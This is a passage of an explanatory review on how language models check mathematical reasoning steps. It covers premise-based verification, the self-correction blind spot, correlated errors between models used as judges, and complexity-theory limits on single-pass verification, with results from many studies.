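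On MATH, the checkers wrongly rejected more correct steps. For solutions with the right answer, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 98.6% to 91.8% for GPT-4o, although GPT-4o lost nothing on GSM8K. This is the reverse of the earlier result with GPT-3.5, where less context meant fewer false alarms. A likely reason is that Mukherjee and colleagues also changed the questions. They ask the model whether the step, seen alone, contains a mathematical error, and separately whether it is consistent with its premises. A step fails if either check finds a fault, so a weak checker has two chances to raise a false alarm.

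Planted errors were easier to find than natural ones. With full context, GPT-4o scored 75.3% on GSM8K solutions with planted errors and 53.8% on solutions with Llama's own errors. With premises, it scored 86.7% and 65.2%. Tests that rely on planted errors can therefore overstate how well a checker performs.

### Errors that a search can find

Accumulation errors make up about half of the wrong steps in PERL, and they account for much of the improvement. A direct check has to recognize at once that a step follows from its premises and that one of those premises is wrong. The premise-based procedure doesn't require this of the model. After the model judges the steps, a program follows the premise links and relabels any step that passed but relies on one that failed. In the baker's solution, if the checker rejects 6 × 8 = 46, the program also catches the faulty 16 in the next step, even if the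 checker passed that step.

On GSM8K solutions that Llama had got wrong, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 48.2% to 55.1% on steps with an error of their own and from 13.2% to 44.9% on accumulation errors. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 60.9% to 75.3% on steps with their own error and from 12.0% to 57.5% on accumulation errors. Part of the overall gain therefore comes from the search rather than from better judgment of individual steps. Running the same search on the verdicts from the full-context check would show how large that part is.

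Relevant earlier steps can also mislead a checker if they contain mistakes. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARES, a method that judges each step using only the question and the earlier steps that have passed. One of the paper's artificial problems has a rule for getting from SG to C6 but none for getting from AZ to SG. A solution invents the missing rule to reach SG, then uses the real one to reach C6. When GPT-4o-mini was shown all the earlier steps, it rejected the first of these steps but accepted the second, because the solution had already listed SG as established. With ARES, it rejected both.

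When the model is unsure about a step, ARES keeps it in the context with a probability equal to the model's confidence in it. It repeats this over many random selections and averages the verdicts on each later step:

*τ* = (1/*N*) × (*E*₁ + *E*₂ + … + *E*ₙ)

Here *N* is the number of selections, and each *E* is the model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely the step is to follow from one selection. For ten steps, 265 selections are enough to bring every average within 0.1 of its true value with 90% probability. This guarantees only that the averages are accurate, and the model's estimates can still be wrong.

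On the artificial problems, GPT-4o-mini's F1 score was 90.3 with ARES and 49.1 when it saw all earlier steps. On more natural solutions, ARES had only a small advantage, with scores of 64.0 against 59.6 on one set and 70.8 against 69.9 on another. You et al. explain that errors spread less in these solutions and that the labels do not always mark the affected steps.

They also varied the amount of irrelevant material and the length of the reasoning separately. A check with all earlier steps in view scored 86.3 on small problems, 79.9 with more irrelevant branches and 76.1 with longer chains. They conclude that length does more harm. But when GPT-4o-mini judged all steps together, its score fell further with more branches (from 87.5 to 77.0) than with longer chains (to 79.6). The scores varied by as much as 20 points between subsets of the data, so the experiment is too noisy to show which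 matters more.

### Splitting a solution without trimming it

Checking each step against only its premises both trims the context and divides the solution into separate checks. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Graph of Verification*, argue that in ordinary prose the benefit comes from the division, and that trimming is risky because a model may pick the wrong premises. Their method checks one paragraph at a time but shows the model all the earlier paragraphs. It stops at the first paragraph that fails, so the model never judges a step that follows an error it has already caught.

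Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, ran this method and the premise-based one on the grade-school part of ProcessBench. The table shows how often each checker located the first error in a faulty solution, with false alarm rates in parentheses.

| Checker | Whole solution | Step by step, premises only | Paragraph by paragraph, all earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|
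| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9% (1.6%) | 58.0% (16.1%) | 68.1% (5.2%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7% (6.7%) | 68.6% (24.9%) | 71.0% (2.6%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.6% (5.7%) | 63.8% (10.9%) | 68.6% (6.7%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.7% (20.7%) | 77.8% (17.1%) | 79.7% (4.7%) |

All four models located more errors and raised fewer false alarms with the full earlier text than with premises alone. Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 located fewer errors with premises alone than when they judged the whole solution at once. Neither way of splitting the solution helped DeepSeek-V3.2, the strongest of the four, locate more errors, though checking by paragraph removed most of its false alarms.

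Sun's test on research-level proofs suggests the same thing. Sun included a sentence-by-sentence version to measure the effect of splitting alone. In that version, Codex 5.4 judged as many proofs correctly as it did when it also had to write out every premise.

Trimming the context is safer when it's obvious which premises each step needs. Fang and colleagues also gave models triangles of sums, in which each row adds up neighboring numbers from the row above. A triangle that starts from eight numbers has 28 additions, and half the triangles had one wrong digit. Qwen2.5-72B's F1 score was 49.5 when it checked the whole triangle at once and 98.1 when it checked each addition in a separate request. When there was only one addition to check, it scored about 99 with both methods.

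Qwen2.5-32B also wrote 18 times as much text for the separate checks as for the whole-triangle checks over the full set of triangles, so the gain may come as much from extra calculation as from the smaller context. Llama 3.3 70B benefited less, scoring 46.6 on the largest triangles when Wang and colleagues used the same method with it. Small error rates add up across a triangle, so a checker that wrongly rejects 3% of correct additions would reject more than half of all correct triangles.

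### Tracing an error to its origin

A mistake may not look wrong until a later step. Converting Melanie's quarters to pennies is correct arithmetic, and the mistake becomes obvious only when a later step gives the total as a number of coins. A checker that sees only the question and the earlier steps can approve the conversion and reject the total.

Wang and colleagues check each part of a solution in both directions. The model judges whether the part follows from what came before, and whether the next part can properly build on it. If the part follows but the next part can't properly build on it, the model divides both into smaller pieces and checks again. It then lists up to five possible sources of the inconsistency, rewrites each one and tests whether the inconsistency disappears. It uses these results to choose the most likely source.

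On the grade-school problems, the new method located 76.8% of first errors with Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 71.0% for the paragraph-by-paragraph method, but false alarms rose from 2.6% to 9.3%. The gain was about one point with DeepSeek-V3.2, and there was none with Qwen2.5-32B. Medical reasoning was much harder to check, because many individually plausible statements can follow a wrong diagnosis. Qwen2.5-32B located 40.0% of first errors in medical reasoning with the new method, compared with 17.8% with a whole-solution check, but it accepted 71.1% of sound solutions, down from 98.7%.

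Mistakes can stay hidden for much longer when a model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. *TrajAudit* (2026) describes a system for finding the decisive error in failed runs of coding agents. When the system picked the wrong step, it picked one that was too late 81% of the time, and on average it was 14.5 steps late. It found 19–26% of errors in the first fifth of a run, compared with 54–57% of those near the middle. An early error leaves more room to guess too late, but the paper also describes a more specific problem, in which a bad plan shows no sign until the code built on it fails.

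*HPFA* (2026) defines the root cause of a failed solution as the earliest step whose correction can recover the right outcome. The model keeps everything before that step, replaces the step, and rewrites everything after it. A harmless slip doesn't count, so the root cause may come after the first false statement. This definition could also pick too early a step, because the model may avoid a later mistake by luck when it rewrites the rest.

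### Does irrelevant text still distract models?

Recent evidence on distraction comes from models solving problems rather than checking reasoning. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added one of three kinds of text to eleven test sets: unrelated documents, unrelated chats, or misleading text that resembled the question. The table shows accuracy on the 2025 AIME competition problems.

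| Model | No added text | Unrelated document | Unrelated chat | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0% | 86.7% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.0% | 69.8% | 69.3% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.7% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 59.3% |

All four are reasoning models, and all lost accuracy. For the two strongest, the losses were about two problems out of 30. They lost far more on some other tasks, particularly when they had to find facts in supplied documents or use tools.

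Irrelevant details inside the problem are closer to what a checker faces. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% of their accuracy on school problems in Bangla when the researchers added two irrelevant details, each with a number. *DAGGER* (2026), also using Bangla problems, found that small reasoning models lost less accuracy than ordinary ones, but still 14 to 20 points. Numbers belonging to a related person or object reduced accuracy the most. A long solution contains many such numbers, although most of them served a purpose at an earlier step.

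These models are from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may be harder to distract. It is also unclear whether longer reasoning protects a model. The reasoning models in *DAGGER* used about five times as many tokens (pieces of text) as the ordinary ones and were more robust. But Lee and colleagues found that when the added text was distracting, accuracy declined as models reasoned longer, because they increasingly worked the distraction into their reasoning.

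## Experiments that change who wrote the step

A checker given exactly the right premises can still approve a wrong step. Miao and colleagues proposed that this can happen because the checker would have made the same mistake itself. Testing this explanation requires experiments that change who wrote the step, or who appears to have written it.

### How shared errors limit a check

Suppose a generator and a checker each get 20% of steps wrong, and the checker misses an error only if it gets the same step wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on the same step 20% × 20% = 4% of the time, so the checker misses 4 of every 20 errors the generator makes. If they get exactly the same steps wrong, it misses all 20.

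Real pairs probably fall in between. If both have error rate *e* and their errors have correlation *r*, they both go wrong on a fraction *e*² + *r* × *e*(1 − *e*) of steps. The table assumes that the checker also rejects any correct step it gets wrong.

| Correlation of errors | Steps where both go wrong | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
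| 0.5 | 12% | 40% | 10% | 65% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

If a checker shares all the errors of the model that wrote the steps, it scores the same as one that always answers "correct", which is close to how GPT-3.5 behaved in 2023. But a checker would also score this way if it could recognize the errors and was lenient towards its own text. Experimenters can test for leniency by keeping the error the same and changing its apparent author. They can test for shared errors by keeping the presentation the same and changing which model made the error.

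### Early tests of self-correction

The first studies asked models to review their own answers, so they did not change who wrote the step. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models could not reliably correct their reasoning without outside feedback. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recounts that trying could even make the answers worse. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right. If its review fixes 6 wrong answers but spoils 8 right ones, its accuracy falls to 78%.

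Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) compared GPT-4's critiques of its own answers with a sound external verifier, a program that accepts only correct solutions. On arithmetic puzzles, graph coloring and planning problems, GPT-4's performance fell when it critiqued its own answers and rose when the verifier checked them. GPT-4 could therefore use reliable verdicts on its answers, but could not produce them itself.

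Stronger models may not be better at correcting their own errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper's hypothesis is that stronger models make fewer shallow errors, so their remaining errors are harder to fix. If so, most of a stronger model's errors may be ones it would repeat when checking its own work.

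### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether a model treats an error differently when the error appears to be its own. Tsui put the same wrong text either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, then let the model continue. In one example, the question is 1 + 1 and the text says that the answer is 3. When the text was in the user's message, the model explained that the answer is 2. When it was in the model's own reply, the model stopped without correcting the error.

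The test has three sets of problems: 286 trivial questions, 1,313 GSM8K solutions in which GPT-4.1 planted an error, and 448 faulty solutions from the data that Lightman and colleagues collected. A model succeeds if it reaches the right final answer. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (success rate with the error in the model's reply) / (success rate with the error in the user's message)

Across 14 open non-reasoning models, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error in the model's reply reduced it by 89.3%. The table shows average success rates.

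| Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Error in the model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K with planted errors | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Faulty solutions written by a model | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Individual models differed widely from these averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-14B with reasoning turned off corrected 0.4%. Two closed models also had blind spots, of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

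The models had not written these errors, so the experiment changes who appears to have written them rather than who actually did. It also changes the model's position in the conversation. A user's message calls for a response, but a reply that already contains an answer may look finished. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate these two changes, and makes claims about conversational role rather than authorship.

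The test also doesn't ask the model to check anything. A direct check includes the solution in the request, so it more closely resembles the condition with the error in the user's message, where these models did fairly well. The blind spot therefore can't explain why GPT-3.5 approved nearly every solution it was shown in 2023.

Tsui also gave three small models their own faulty ProcessBench solutions in a user message. They reached the right answer for 6.1% (Qwen2-7B), 6.4% (Qwen2.5-7B) and 9.9% (Llama 3.1 8B) of them. With planted GSM8K errors in the user message, Qwen2.5-7B had succeeded 89.5% of the time and Llama 65.2%.

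So changing the apparent author fixed at most about one in ten of these models' natural errors. In the other cases, the models may have repeated the mistake or been unable to solve the problem at all. The comparison with planted errors is rough, because the natural errors come from problems the models had already failed, many of them at olympiad level. But even without the two hardest sets, the models reached the right answer only 10.5% to 12.5% of the time.

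### Why "Wait" might work

Tsui attributes the blind spot to post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model trained on general text into an assistant. The examples used at this stage are mostly polished answers, and few include a mistake that is then corrected. To measure this, Tsui counted words and phrases that can introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "But", "However", "Hold on" and "Hmm".

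In five common collections of training examples for ordinary assistants, the median example contained none of these markers, and 95% of examples contained at most one. In two collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. These raw counts exaggerate the difference, because reasoning models write much longer answers and often use "but" and "however" without correcting a mistake.

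A training experiment gives stronger evidence. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples were not mathematical, yet the model also corrected more mathematical errors. On GSM8K, its success rate rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in its own reply, but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when the error was in the user's message. Because the blind spot is calculated from the ratio of these two rates, that fall accounts for a small part of its reduction on GSM8K.

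### Telling a model to audit its own reasoning

Models can miss errors that appear to be their own, even when asked to look for them. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, among a model's own thoughts. They kept only the tasks in which the model carried on without correcting the claim, then told the model to check its reasoning and name any wrong result. In the other conditions, they also repeated the claim word for word in a user's message, a calculator's output, or a "memory" block within the system message, which normally holds a developer's instructions.

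The table shows how often the model explicitly rejected the claim on arithmetic problems, with 30 tasks per model.

| Model | Only in its own thoughts | Also in a user's message | Also from a calculator | Also in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
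| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

At least one outside label produced a significant increase in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task tested. Repeating the claim among Qwen's thoughts raised the rate by only 7 points, which could be chance, so the increase probably doesn't come simply from showing the model where to look. Putting the repeated claim in plain brackets raised Qwen's rate from 17% to 33%, and an unlabeled tag raised it to 40%, so part of the effect comes from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text. General warnings that earlier thoughts might contain errors did not help.

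The outside labels did not significantly change how often the models got the final answer right. The models often recalculated correctly without mentioning the false claim. The experiment therefore measures whether a model reports an error, which is different from whether it can avoid being misled by it. A supervisor who relies on the model's reports would miss errors that it worked around without mentioning them.

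Chen and colleagues conclude that the label matters more than the word "Wait", because a user's message without the word usually worked at least as well as one with it. But the question isn't settled, since Tsui had already brought back most of the missing corrections by putting "Wait" in the model's own reply, without changing the label.

### A mathematical account of the blind spot

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) treat an error as a small disturbance to the internal state that a model carries forward as it writes. Each step of writing can stretch or shrink the disturbance. They multiply these effects and take the spectral radius of the product, *ρ*, which describes whether a disturbance grows or fades in the long run. Their main theorem is that a model has a blind spot exactly when *ρ* is at least 1.

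The theorem assumes that each step can amplify a disturbance only by a limited amount, that each new state is the old one plus a smooth change, and that the largest eigenvalue of the product occurs only once. The proof also requires that an outside error enter the model as text and that the model's own error enter as a disturbance to its state. In Tsui's experiment, however, both errors enter as text.

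A second theorem states that a word such as "Wait" triggers correction if its effect on the state, *κ*, is large enough:

*κ* > (1 − *ρ*) / (1 + *ρ*)

When *ρ* is 1 or more, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so any word should work. Petrova and Vejsiu instead call the condition vacuous in that case and say that reinforcement learning must first lower *ρ*, but "Wait" works on models without that training. They use *ρ* = 0.95 to reproduce Tsui's result, even though their main theorem rules out a blind spot at that value.

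The reported measurements are inconsistent too. The paper gives an average blind spot of 64.5% for four models, but their individual rates (64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%) average 36%. The paper does not yet offer a usable explanation.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, having a different model check the steps could help, provided the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

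Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not measure how often errors coincide overall. Answering a question is also a different task from checking a step.

Models agree on wrong answers partly because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. On one of them, every model chose the same wrong option out of nine, and on six others, 36 of the 37 did. Agreement this strong could also mean the answer key is wrong.

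Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers to mark the other models' answers, much like regenerate and compare with a second model. The marking model overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. A checker weaker than the generator can therefore raise many false alarms, even if the two make different errors.

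*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) comes closer to testing a direct check. Nine models judged whether written answers from 39 models were correct, without seeing an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama had scored 51%.

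Leniency towards its own text can't explain why a judge favors a different model. Shared errors can, although the judge may also prefer a familiar style. The researchers measured the resemblance between two models' mistakes as

*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. Across 130 models, *κ* tended to be higher among more capable ones. If that trend continues, finding a strong checker with different errors will become harder.

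More recent models still share errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) had 38 models, including one from the GPT-5.6 family, answer questions from ten test sets five times each. They adjusted for tempting wrong answers by measuring how strongly each one attracted the other models. Even after this adjustment, pairs of models on average gave the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

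They also compared how the models write, using responses to unrelated open-ended prompts. A compression program can store two responses together in less space if they share patterns. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, excess agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 among the model pairs whose writing was most alike by this measure and 0.086 among the least alike pairs. Excess agreement barely varied with how much the responses differed in meaning.

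This suggests using a checker that writes differently from the generator, but Tieman and Markou did not test whether such a checker catches more errors. In SelfCheck, checks by GPT-3.5 improved GPT-4's results on GSM8K when GPT-4's own checks did not, though on few questions.

### Rechecking during reasoning

Reasoning models often correct themselves while working, so a model doesn't have to repeat its mistakes when it rechecks its work. In Tsui's test, these models had little or no blind spot. Qwen3-32B, which can run with reasoning on or off, corrected an average of 4.5% of errors in its own reply with reasoning off and 89.4% with it on. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised the rate to 79.3%, which shows that the model had the knowledge to correct most of these errors even when it didn't.

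Those errors came from outside the model, but reasoning models also repair their own. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped how the steps depend on one another in 1,260 solutions by five models, three of them reasoning models. On average, the reasoning models checked a recent step 19.1 times per solution and their final answer 6.1 times. Where a check led to an explicit correction, a Gemini model judged 64% of the original steps and 84% of the replacements correct. The replacements also fed into a correct final answer more often than the original steps did (20% against 5%).

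By that measure, most of the replaced steps were already correct. The Gemini model saw only the earlier steps that each step depended on, so it could have approved steps that followed correctly from a mistake. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that a checker always repeats the author's errors. An arithmetic slip may not recur when the model recalculates, but an error caused by a false belief about a formula probably will.

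Checks of a finished answer seem to achieve less. *ReasoningFlow* cites Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), among others, for the finding that most of these checks end by restating the answer, whether or not it is right. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in the middle of solutions. When four reasoning models worked on competition mathematics, about 85–95% of their rechecks confirmed the earlier result, as classified by GPT-5.

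Even a good checker will confirm most results if most of them are correct. If 10% of the rechecked results are wrong, a perfect checker will confirm 90% of results, and one that misses half of the errors will confirm 95%. Both figures fall within the range that Long and colleagues report, so the range is weak evidence of how many errors the models miss.

Many rechecks seem to be unnecessary. Long and colleagues built a system that looks up similar past rechecks and tells the model to move on if those rarely found an error. This cut the text the models wrote by up to 20.3% with little change in accuracy, so the skipped checks can't have been preventing many wrong answers.

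## What theory says about checking and solving

It may seem odd that models check reasoning so badly, because checking someone's work usually takes less effort than doing it. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, has a precise version of this idea, but that version only partly applies to ordinary written solutions.

### Answers that are quick to check

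A person can factor 8,633 by dividing it by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5 and so on) until one divides it evenly, which first happens at the 24th prime, 89. Someone who has the factors can confirm with one multiplication that 89 × 97 = 8,633. The factors are a certificate, a short piece of text that lets a fixed procedure confirm an answer quickly.

The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems that have such a certificate whenever the answer is "yes". "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the time to check it grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Sudoku, extended to grids of any size, is in NP. The certificate is a completed grid, and the procedure confirms that it keeps the given numbers and repeats no number in any row, column or box, of which a standard grid has 27 in total. Every known method for solving Sudoku can take exponentially long as the grid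 grows. Most experts believe that finding a certificate is sometimes much harder than checking one, but nobody has proved it, and the question is known as the P versus NP problem.

There may be no short proof that a problem has no solution. A completed grid proves that a puzzle has a solution, but no comparably short proof is known for puzzles that have none. Written solutions make both kinds of claim. Substituting *x* = 3 into an equation can confirm that 3 is a solution, but not that it is the only one. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, calls this the completeness blind spot.

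*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies to language models the intuition that checking a solution is easier than finding one. Solving a problem means finding a chain of deductions from the question to the answer, while checking only means confirming that a given chain holds. Checking is therefore easier if each deduction is easy to check.

### Why a written step is not a certificate

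Steps in ordinary prose usually leave something out. To check the step "*n*² is even, so *n* is even", the checker has to find the premise that *n* is a whole number, since the step fails for √2. It also has to recall what "even" means and supply the missing argument that odd numbers have odd squares.

Other steps give a result without showing the work. "The first 40 primes add up to 3,087" is short and correct, but the obvious way to check it is to list the primes and add them again. If the solution gave the running totals (2, 5, 10, 17 and so on), a checker could confirm one small addition at a time.

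Formal proof languages avoid much of this problem, because a program checks every line by fixed rules. But someone must first translate the prose into the formal language. Yin points out that if a language model translates it, the program certifies only the statement the model wrote, which may not match the original.

Models often redo the work when they check prose. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's solutions and write out their reasoning before each verdict. The checkers tended to produce their own answer and compare it with the given one. Another model read the reasoning and judged that the checker's own answer contained a mistake in 39.1% of the false alarms on hard problems. A checker that works this way has little advantage over a solver.

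### What a one-word verdict can compute

A language model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. A layer can process many parts of the input at once, but it can build only on the results of earlier layers. Each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, which can build on it. If the model answers "correct" or "wrong" without writing any reasoning first, the answer has to come from a single pass, however many steps the check requires in sequence.

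Theorists compare one pass through a model to a circuit of logic gates whose depth stays the same as the input grows. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a polynomial number of gates, some of which may take a majority vote. Earlier work showed that transformers, the networks behind nearly all large language models, can solve only problems in TC⁰ if they answer immediately.

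Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what writing adds. Let CoT(*t*(*n*)) be the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve by writing *t*(*n*) tokens after an input of length *n*. Their main result is

TIME(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ CoT(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ SPACE(*t*(*n*) + log *n*)

TIME(*t*) contains the problems that a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer, can solve in about *t* steps. SPACE(*s*) contains the problems it can solve with about *s* cells of memory. Each token a language model writes can carry out at least one step of serial computation.

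| Tokens written before the answer | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems that need about log *n* cells of memory |
| About *n* | Every problem that a finite-state machine can solve, and some others |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P, those solvable in polynomial time |

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey, lists a tighter limit for the second row. A transformer with the kind of attention real models use stays within TC⁰ even with about log *n* tokens.

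Writing helps with tasks such as tracking five cups through a series of shuffles. A finite-state machine can do this by storing the current arrangement and updating it after each shuffle. In the proof, the transformer writes the machine's current state as a token, and on the next pass it looks up the next item in the input, works out the new state and writes that. Without writing, it would have to combine all the shuffles within its fixed number of layers.

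The theorem assumes that the precision of the model's numbers grows only logarithmically with the text's length. The left-hand side also assumes an idealized form of attention and a slight change to how the network normalizes its values. The claim that writing adds power depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ doesn't contain every problem a finite-state machine can solve. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ equals P.

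Merrill and Sabharwal also caution that a transformer may be able to represent a method without being able to learn it. The limits concern inputs of growing length, so they don't determine whether a particular model can check a particular step in one pass.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured these limits in small transformers. The task was to combine a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, with 60 possible results. Without writing intermediate results, two-layer models kept track of about 8 rearrangements, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110. Four-layer models that wrote each intermediate result solved every length tested, up to 128. When the researchers replaced the intermediate results with filler, accuracy fell to about 1 in 60, the same as guessing.

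Although they tested solving, not checking, He and colleagues also conclude that a model can check a long solution in a single pass if each step follows with little computation from the question and a few earlier steps. The model can then check all the steps in parallel and combine the results. If a step leaves out a long serial computation, the model has to redo that computation and may need to write out intermediate steps.

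So a model that answers in one word could check the sum of the primes more easily when the running total is written out than when only the final sum is given. This limit is unlikely to explain the failures of 2023, though, because most steps in grade-school solutions are as small as 6 × 8 = 48, and in the checks by Ling and colleagues, GPT-3.5 could write its reasoning before giving a verdict.

### The generation-verification gap

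Complexity theory describes the best possible checker, but it doesn't tell us whether a given model checks well enough to be useful. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this by how much a checker improves a generator's answers. Let *J*(*f*) be the average score of the answers from generator *f*. Let *f*[*w*(*û*_*g*)] be the same generator after each answer receives a weight *w* based on its score *û* from checker *g*. The generation-verification gap is

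gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*[*w*(*û*_*g*)]) − *J*(*f*)

In the simplest case, right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, and the checker either keeps or discards each answer. The gap is the accuracy of the answers it keeps minus the accuracy of all the answers. Suppose a model answers one question 100 times and is right 60 times. If the checker keeps 50 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, 50 of the 70 it keeps are right, or 71.4%. The gap is 11.4 points. The relative gap divides this by the room for improvement, here 40 points, which gives about 29%.

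On any one question, the gap is positive whenever the catch rate is higher than the false alarm rate. A positive gap therefore shows only that the checker does better than guessing. It doesn't show that the model checks better than it solves, although the name can suggest that.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models, which have not had post-training. On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Medium and large models gained when they reasoned in writing before giving a score, but some medium-sized ones gained nothing when the score came from a one-word verdict. When models reasoned in writing, the relative gap on GSM8K grew steadily with training compute.

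On 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, the gap was about zero for Qwen-2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It was 17 points for the 72-billion-parameter model, which solved 8.8% of the puzzles. Sudoku should favor checking, because any completed grid can be checked quickly. At this size, a checker only has to read 12 rows, columns and boxes, but the smaller models apparently could not do this.

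On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point even for the largest Qwen-2 model, which answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that checking adds little here because a model has either learned a fact or hasn't. When they trained models on the answers that passed the models' own checks, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds.

Later work complicates the result on trivia. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models on invented facts, such as a cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognize the right answer before they could produce it, and with enough training the gap usually closed. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the answers declined faster than their ability to recognize them. When the researchers changed a fact, the models gave the new answer but often accepted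 both versions as correct.

The two studies may not conflict. Davidson and colleagues gave models right and wrong answers to judge, while Song and colleagues had models judge their own. A model is likely to find its own wrong answers plausible. Song and colleagues also used models trained on real text. These models may have seen many of the facts often enough for the difference to disappear, or too rarely for it to develop.

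Reasoning models have not shown this growth with scale either. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, though they improved the answers of other model families. The paper's explanation is that these models already check while they solve. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. If this explanation is right, the errors left in a finished solution are ones the model's checks have already missed.

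Gains for all pairings were larger on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on questions that require specialist or everyday knowledge. A model needs much the same knowledge to check an answer about chemistry as to give one.

Errors are also harder to detect when the generator is stronger. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake and reason consistently from it. Filtering answers with a checker therefore helps weaker generators more. On one set of fairly easy problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points, but by only 2.5 after GPT-4o filtered the answers of both.

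Even so, a model need not be able to solve a problem before it can check an answer. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves this for checkers that score an answer by how much training has raised its probability. Such a checker can rank every right answer above every wrong one even if training raises the chance of producing a right answer by no more than a constant factor, so a chance that began at one in a billion can remain tiny. One of the paper's examples is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, which is hard to find but easy to check.

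### How small error rates add up

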